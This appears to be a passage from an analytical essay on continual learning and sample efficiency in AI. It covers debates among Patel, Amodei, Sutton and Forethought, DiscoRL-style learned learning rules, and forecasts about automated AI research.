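Stronger models write better notes. In ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra played well when it carried only its notes from move to move, but it did much better when it also kept its hidden reasoning, so the notes evidently left out a lot that mattered. Saved programs can be even more useful than notes. For example, Python helpers let Claude Sonnet 4.6 solve many more Brainfuck problems. A saved program is probably the closest a model with fixed weights can come to keeping a skill, if a program can express that skill.

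Patel doubts that notes can replace practice. In an essay that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he imagines teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next student, who has to play from those alone. Patel has seen something similar when writing essays with a language model. After he rewrites a few of its paragraphs, its suggestions become good, but by the next session they no longer fit his style.

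Mowshowitz thinks users could fix much of this by saving good examples of their style and supplying them at the start. He also points out that a model, unlike a student, can repeat the same attempt from the same state as often as the user likes. Saving examples may well solve the essay problem, since a few paragraphs had been enough to teach the model. It's a less convincing solution for the saxophone, because the player's skill is hard to put into words.

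### A test that is still missing

None of these papers shows a model learning a long series of unrelated skills while in use, keeping them, and needing fewer resources to learn the later ones. O'Neill and colleagues use a fairly long series, but it consists of single facts. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* covers three distinct skills, and researchers supplied the examples for each.

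That paper does measure whether earlier tasks help with later ones. If *R*ᵢ,ⱼ is the score on task *j* after training on the first *i* tasks, the benefit for task *k* is

*R*ₖ₋₁,ₖ − *R*₀,ₖ

This is the model's head start on a task it hasn't trained on yet. But a model with a head start may not learn any faster, as Shuvaev and colleagues found with their photograph network. A test of the accumulation claim would also have to record how many examples or attempts the model needed for each new task.

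The choice of tasks would matter too, because a model learning closely related tasks could save resources by reusing knowledge, as a Spanish speaker does when learning Italian. Unrelated tasks leave little to reuse except general habits of learning, such as knowing what to practise or what to write down. So if the model needed fewer resources to learn each new task even when the tasks were unrelated, that would be especially good evidence that it was becoming a better learner.

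### Whether AI systems need to learn on the job

Amodei thinks broad training and long contexts may be enough for AI systems to do most expert work, even if they can't write what they learn into their weights. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, he said that a trained model already knows far more than any employee, and that a million tokens of context is as much as a person reads in days or weeks. He described learning from context as somewhat weaker and shorter-lived than a person's learning on the job. Anthropic is also working on continual learning, and he saw a good chance of a solution within one or two years.

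Patel is more doubtful. Earlier in the interview, he gave the example of his video editors, who improve over many months as they learn his and his audience's tastes. A language model picks clips from a transcript fairly well, but he has no way to help it improve as he would help an employee. Amodei answered that programmers rarely complain that Claude hasn't spent a year at their company, because it can read the company's code in one session. Patel thinks programming is unusual because the code records much of what a newcomer has to learn.

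Both may be right about their own examples. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, six months of full-time work comes to about two million words, which isn't far beyond a context of a million tokens. But an editor learns much of the job by watching footage and seeing how people react to it, and that would take far more space. Standard attention over two million tokens also requires about 400 times as many comparisons as the Kalamang grammar did. Amodei regards longer contexts as an engineering problem that developers can solve by training models on longer texts and finding enough memory to run them. That would let a model hold six months of experience, but AdA's results suggest that a longer memory helps much more when the system has been trained to use it.

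Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, has a more basic objection. He argued in a September 2025 interview with Patel that language models lack goals and don't learn from experience. A system needs goals to learn from experience, because it can do so only if some results count as better than others. In Patel's paraphrase, the conclusion is that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need a custom practice environment to learn Excel, though Patel wasn't sure Sutton would put it this way.

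Reinforcement learning weakens the part of the objection about goals, since it rewards models for completing tasks. The part about experience still applies to a deployed model, whose weights stop changing when it is released to real users. Amodei again answers that the practice environments are meant to provide breadth.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply Mowshowitz also quotes, thinks that reinforcement learning could work much like human learning on the job, where people notice that something went well or badly and adjust. In his view, current models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each update, but these are differences of degree and are shrinking. Unreliable self-assessment is a serious obstacle in deployment, because a model that trains on its own mistaken judgements will get better at the wrong thing.

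Patel gave a 50% chance that AI systems will learn on the job as well as people do by 2032. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, gave the same chance for the end of 2028. He expects companies to start by retraining their models on recent work every week, and later every day, so the models would accumulate learning through a process their developers designed. He expects more elegant methods to follow soon afterwards, because AI systems would by then be doing much of the research.

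## AI systems that search for better learning methods

Kokotajlo expects AI systems to do much of the research soon. If they do, they might find a learning method that spares later systems the heavy training, as the replacement claim predicts. Researchers have already used automatic search to find a learning rule that works in games not used in the search, but agents that use the rule still practise a great deal. So far, the idea that AI systems will solve sample efficiency is supported more by argument than by results.

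### How DiscoRL finds a learning rule

Gradient descent can improve a network's outputs only if it has targets, which specify what those outputs should have been. AlphaZero's designers chose the targets themselves. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper in *Nature*, describes DiscoRL, a system in which a second network produces the targets instead.

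1. The second network, or meta-network, starts with random weights, so its first targets are useless.
2. A large population of agents plays, each in its own game. The meta-network receives an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and returns targets for its move probabilities and predictions.
3. Gradient descent moves the agent's outputs towards those targets.
4. The search program measures how much reward the agents now earn. It works backwards through their updates to calculate which small change to the meta-network would have raised that reward, and makes the change.
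5. Fresh agents regularly replace the old ones, so the rule has to suit beginners as well as experienced players.

To illustrate the fourth step, suppose an agent has a single weight of 0, each update moves the weight halfway to its target, and each unit of weight adds 2 to the reward. A target of 1 brings the weight to 0.5. A target of 1.1 would have brought it to 0.55 and earned 0.1 more reward, so the program adjusts the meta-network to set higher targets in such situations.

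The search also determines some of what the agents predict. A standard agent predicts quantities that its designers chose, such as future reward. DiscoRL's agents also output numbers with no assigned meaning, and the search has to find a use for them. Oh and colleagues report that these numbers came to predict large rewards and how unpredictable the agent's own moves would be. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) had already described an earlier system that found a substitute for the value function. That search used only toy problems, but the rule it found still had some success on Atari games.

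People still chose the agents' networks, the use of gradient descent and the games. But the result is the kind that the replacement claim requires, because a new agent starts from random weights and receives only the rule. Tandon and colleagues' outer loop instead supplied trained starting weights.

### What the rule costs and what it saves

The first version of the rule, Disco57, came from a search on 57 Atari games. Oh and colleagues tested it without changes on two other collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those games to the search to get Disco103, and tested both versions on three further games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. The rules equalled or beat the best existing algorithms on several of these benchmarks. They also worked for agents with more weights and more training data than those in the search. Searching on a larger and more varied set of games produced a better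 rule.

A high final score doesn't show that an agent learned from little play, however. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that finding Disco103 took 2,048 cores of Google's specialised chips for 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours. Finding the best version of Disco57 took about 600 million steps in each Atari game, or roughly 34.2 billion in total, and individual agents in the search practised for 20 to 200 million steps.

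Suppose that the rule halved the practice an agent needed, from 200 million steps to 100 million. The search would then break even in trial and error after

34,200,000,000 / 100,000,000 = 342 agents

Because DeepMind has published Disco103 for anyone to use, enough agents could easily be trained with it to make up for the search that found it. But 100 million steps would still be hundreds of times as much play as BBF gets, so a rule could make up for its search and still leave agents as dependent on large amounts of training as before.

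Gaspard also tested Disco103 with much less practice. He trained small agents for 4 million steps on six tasks and compared them with agents using DQN, which people designed about ten years earlier. He also tested GREMLIN, a rule he had found by using DiscoRL's method on 16 artificial games. The table shows the average score of five agents on each task, and higher scores are better.

| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
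|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 beat DQN on only two of the six tasks. The comparison may be unfair to Disco103, because the search that produced it used larger networks that took screen images as input, while Gaspard's agents received a short list of numbers describing the game's state. Results also varied a lot between agents. Even so, the test gives no sign that the machine-made rule is consistently more sample-efficient than an old human-made one.

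*Nature*'s title is accurate about performance, but DiscoRL is at most a first step towards replacement. It shows that a resource-intensive search can produce a reusable way of learning, but not that the search can produce one that needs little experience.

### The plan to automate the search

DiscoRL's designers decided in advance which part of learning it would search over. Automated researchers could in principle look anywhere, including at ideas nobody has tried. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay describing this plan leaves open whether systems without human-level sample efficiency can solve the remaining research problems. In it, Patel complains that people either dismiss the idea of AI speeding up AI research or assume that it will produce a god.

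Patel (2025) had expressed his own doubts earlier, in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, arguing that if a human-like learner were close, the present effort to build skills into models by training on checkable outcomes would be doomed. But this effort is only weak evidence of what AI companies expect, because a skill they build this year can earn money this year, even if a better learner later makes the effort obsolete.

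Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes a detailed case that the plan can work. The argument has four parts.

1. AI systems will match human researchers at AI research while they still need far more data than people do to learn a new skill.
2. Research will then speed up so much that AI systems find a learning method about as sample-efficient as a person's, or better.
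3. Learning methods carry over to new kinds of task much better than trained networks do.
4. A method developed inside a data centre will therefore also work outside it, and will need only about as much data on each job as a person learns from.

"Match" has a definite meaning here. A company using only AI systems would have to make a year's worth of progress, at the rate of 2020 to 2025, as fast as one using only people with no AI developed after 2020. People and AI systems have different strengths, so Forethought guesses that the two together might then supply ten times as much research labour as people alone. If labour accounts for half of research progress and computation for the other half, software would improve about

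10^0.5 ≈ 3

times as fast, and AI overall about twice as fast. Forethought calls these numbers very rough.

The second part is harder to support from past trends. Forethought extrapolates from software progress, which lets developers reach the same abilities with less computation and data. But it concedes that much of the measured gain may come from better data, and that nobody knows how much the sample efficiency of training has improved. Patel suspects it has hardly improved. He points out that openly released models trail the best commercial ones by only about four months. Competitors can copy data, but not training tricks, by querying a rival's model, so he infers that data accounts for most of the progress. This isn't conclusive, because competitors might also rediscover the tricks or read about them. If he's right, though, a threefold speedup of the existing trend could mostly produce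 better data.

Forethought therefore relies partly on people as proof that efficient learning is possible, and partly on there being several ways to achieve it. AI researchers might improve training from scratch, improve learning from context, improve training on data made by an older model, or find an entirely new approach. Learning from context and training on an older model's data would still rely on heavy training. Efficient training from scratch would satisfy the replacement claim, but Forethought is unsure that this route will reach human level. Its forecast for jobs could come true even if every efficient learner still started from a heavily trained model.

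### How much research AI systems do

According to the companies' own figures, AI systems are doing a rapidly growing share of the work while people choose its direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. This is a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour.

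People still intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI warns that research as a whole will probably speed up less than these figures suggest, because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the new bottlenecks.

Anthropic published its own index later that month. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages, which are better evidence of who did the work than of how much it advanced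 research.

The choice of what to try matters more for finding a new learning method. According to the news site gentic.news, Anthropic compared models' suggestions for the next step in research sessions with what people had chosen. The best model's suggestion was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. That is a fast improvement, but picking the next step in a project is much easier than judging which project is worth starting, and people were still better at choosing projects.

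Tests outside ordinary research work show similar results. *Automating AI Research*, by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a test in which agents try to improve small language models by training them further. By April 2026, the best agents' models scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the developers' own versions. In another test, a model tries to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of 2.9 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved 52 times in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of 4 times.

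The second result is impressive, but the faster program does the same training in less time, without reducing the number of examples a network needs. Clark thinks AI systems can't yet invent radical ideas and may not have to, because the field mostly advances by enlarging a system, fixing what breaks and enlarging it again. He may well be right that this is enough to automate AI development. But that would automate a brute-force approach, and the replacement claim depends on one of the rare ideas that change how much training a system needs.

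AI systems have found some new learning algorithms. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and revise programs, searched for ways to learn games with hidden information, such as poker. One result was a new form of regret minimisation, a method that repeatedly shifts a strategy towards moves that would have done better. AlphaEvolve's algorithms beat the best existing ones. In one respect this is closer to replacement than DiscoRL is, because heavily trained models found algorithms that run without them. However, regret minimisation usually runs on a game whose rules the program already has, so a better version mainly saves computation. An algorithm that cut the data needed to train a large model would be much stronger evidence.

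Forethought expects AI systems to match people despite their weaknesses, because they have read more than any person, work faster and can run in many copies. It considers the objection that some parts of AI research offer very little data to learn from and so require human sample efficiency. It answers that people would keep doing those parts, and that without people, AI systems would get by with constant checking, repeated tests and long reasoning.

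That answer seems reasonable for work where a mistake eventually shows up in a test, but it's less reassuring for inventing a new way to learn. Few inventions have been as important as the transformer, so an AI system has few examples to study, and a promising idea may perform badly for a long time before someone makes it work. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that a very good automated researcher would probably be worse at finding new paradigms in particular. So the first part of Forethought's argument could hold for research on average but fail for the discovery that the second part needs.

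### Whether a learning method carries over

Forethought uses three examples to argue that trained networks generalise poorly, but the methods that train them generalise much better. A network that has mastered chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method works for both games. Researchers developed the transformer for text, but it also works well for images, sound and robot control. Human brains evolved when people were hunters, but they can learn string theory.

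The distinction is a good one, but only the human example shows sample efficiency carrying over. AlphaZero's method worked for Go but still needed an enormous number of practice games. Transformers can learn from images, but they usually need a lot of them. The examples are also all successes. The transformer is well known because it proved widely useful, while few people remember methods that worked on one kind of data and failed on another.

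In some systems, the learning method is itself part of a trained network. AdA's procedure for exploring a new task exists only in its weights, and DeepMind never showed that it works outside XLand. TabPFN's procedure depends on the tables its designers invented. Forethought therefore treats learning from context as an in-between case, and expects it to require the model to store thoughts in a richer form than words. Someone who hopes for an efficient method of this kind can't rely on the record of hand-written algorithms.

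Gaspard's experiment is more informative because it moves from artificial worlds to human-designed ones. Each training game consisted of neural networks with random weights that determined how the game responded to a move and how much reward the player received. He kept only games in which a DQN agent could beat simple patterns of moves. On three groups of these games, GREMLIN closed 88%, 97% and 98% of the gap between random play and DQN. It closed an average of 96% of the gap on four similar games not used in the search.

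The learning rule did much worse on the six human-designed tasks, where its average scores closed between 19% and 65% of the gap between the untrained rule and DQN. It still beat the untrained rule on every task, so some of its effectiveness carried over. Gaspard can't tell whether the drop came from too little variety in the games or too little training. His search took 224.8 million steps, a small fraction of the number Disco57's search took, and DiscoRL's better results on unfamiliar games suggest that scale and variety help.

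Forethought proposes testing for transfer throughout the search to deal with this. AI researchers would develop a method on some computer tasks, such as mathematics and programming, and test it on others, such as an online role-playing game, specialised accounting software or government IT systems. They would also test it on a few real jobs, and repeat all this until the method worked everywhere. Forethought thinks a deliberate search has a large advantage over evolution, because evolution never selected people for their ability to learn jobs such as accounting.

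DiscoRL's designers did something similar when they tested Disco57 on new collections of games, so the procedure is practical. But each repetition uses the test tasks to choose between methods, so after enough repetitions the chosen method may suit those tasks in particular. The AI companies would need fresh tasks for the final check. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) gives an example of a difference that a test set could miss. In the benchmarks where Disco103 did well, an agent learns alone. When two agents learn while cooperating, every change in one alters the problem the other faces, as also happens in most workplaces.

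### The paradigm tax

Forethought's main reservation is that AI systems may be worse at using and improving the new methods they invent than at working with old ones. Current models work well with the transformer because their training data includes millions of articles, tutorials, answers and programs about it, far more than the original paper. A newly invented method would have no such material, so the research ability of the model that invented it could fall back below human level. Forethought calls this loss a paradigm tax.

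Adding the invention's write-up to the next model's training text would help only a little, because models learn poorly from a handful of documents. The company would have to generate a large and varied set of examples, at considerable cost. An efficient learner could pick up a new method from one paper, as a person can, but the AI researchers would need such examples until they found a way to learn efficiently.

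The Brainfuck experiments support the worry, because the language's documentation alone was of little use to the models. They also suggest a way around it, since agents did far better when they could run their code and work through Python. An AI system looking for a new learning method could likewise test it directly and write it in familiar code. But tests give a program a clear pass or fail within seconds, whereas the value of a learning method may become clear only in a large training run.

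Forethought notes that human researchers also have to learn a new technique slowly, since nobody has ten years' experience with it. Thousands of copies of a model could practise with it at once. Forethought expects AI systems to eventually become much better than people at learning new paradigms, though not at the start.

It concludes that the tax would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating. In its example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and another month to reach superintelligence. If a bottleneck makes each stage 50% longer, the stages take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second is still four times as fast as the first.

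This assumes that the delay is proportionally the same at both stages. It could be proportionally larger at the second, because a second new method could build on the first, and a model would then lack human writing about either. In Forethought's example, the second stage would lose its advantage only if it lengthened from one month to six while the first lengthened from four to six, so a moderate increase in the delay wouldn't overturn the conclusion. But the conclusion depends heavily on the assumed speeds, for which nobody has direct evidence. Forethought would be surprised if all the data problems together more than doubled the length of the process.

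### Missing data and missing tests

Reed (2026) raised a different objection in *The Goodhart Singularity*, published four months before Forethought's essay. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed thinks that AI systems shut in a data centre would keep getting better at their own tests without getting much better at anything else.

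Reed argues in part that the data for most kinds of work don't exist. Models learned to program so well because programmers' work is itself recorded as text. For most other jobs, the written record consists of advice and commentary. He compares training on it to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. A more sample-efficient method learns more from each example, but he points out that it gains nothing when there are no relevant examples.

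This argument is persuasive about skills that a model must have before it starts a job. It is weaker against a system that can learn after it starts, because a new employee usually has no record of the job either and learns by doing it. Reed anticipates this reply and doubts that anyone could develop such a learner in isolation, since researchers would need a realistic and varied set of problems, as evolution had, to tell a good method from a bad one.

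Reed's evidence that tests mislead comes from programming, where tests should be most reliable. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. For other work, the right answer may not exist yet. For example, customers show whether they want a product by buying it or not, and Reed argues that even a very intelligent simulator couldn't predict their reactions.

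The missing tests are a bigger problem for the replacement claim than the missing data, because they affect the search itself. But researchers can find an efficient learner without simulating every job. They need tasks that are new to the learner and have results they can check, and ARC-AGI-3 shows that people can build at least some. Such tasks could even include delayed or misleading feedback. But the designers would choose the kinds of delay and error, so a method could do well on their tasks and badly on a real employer's. A search inside a data centre could plausibly produce a good candidate, but researchers would have to use it outside the data centre to find out how good it was.

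Forethought expects the last stage to go quickly if organisations cooperate. For each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and surroundings for four months, which would yield about 300 years of experience. Forethought admits that companies may refuse to share data that give them a competitive advantage, but it expects private deals in which the resulting AI works only for the company that supplied the data. It guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the research explosion.

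Reed expects recordings to be much less useful. He told Transformer that if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, it would take months to collect enough data to begin, the first attempt would fail, and researchers would need more time to learn how to use the data. According to the article, recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current methods. Practice environments are also hard to produce quickly. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds them for AI developers, said the work depends heavily on scarce human experts.

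Both forecasts involve months of recording, and they differ mainly in the kind of system that learns from the recordings. Forethought assumes that an efficient learner will already exist by then, so messy data will be good enough, as they are for people. Reed has in mind systems more like today's, which need clean examples and many attempts. The recordings would therefore be most valuable after the search for better learning methods had succeeded, but people who doubt that the search can succeed in isolation would expect companies to need the recordings before then.
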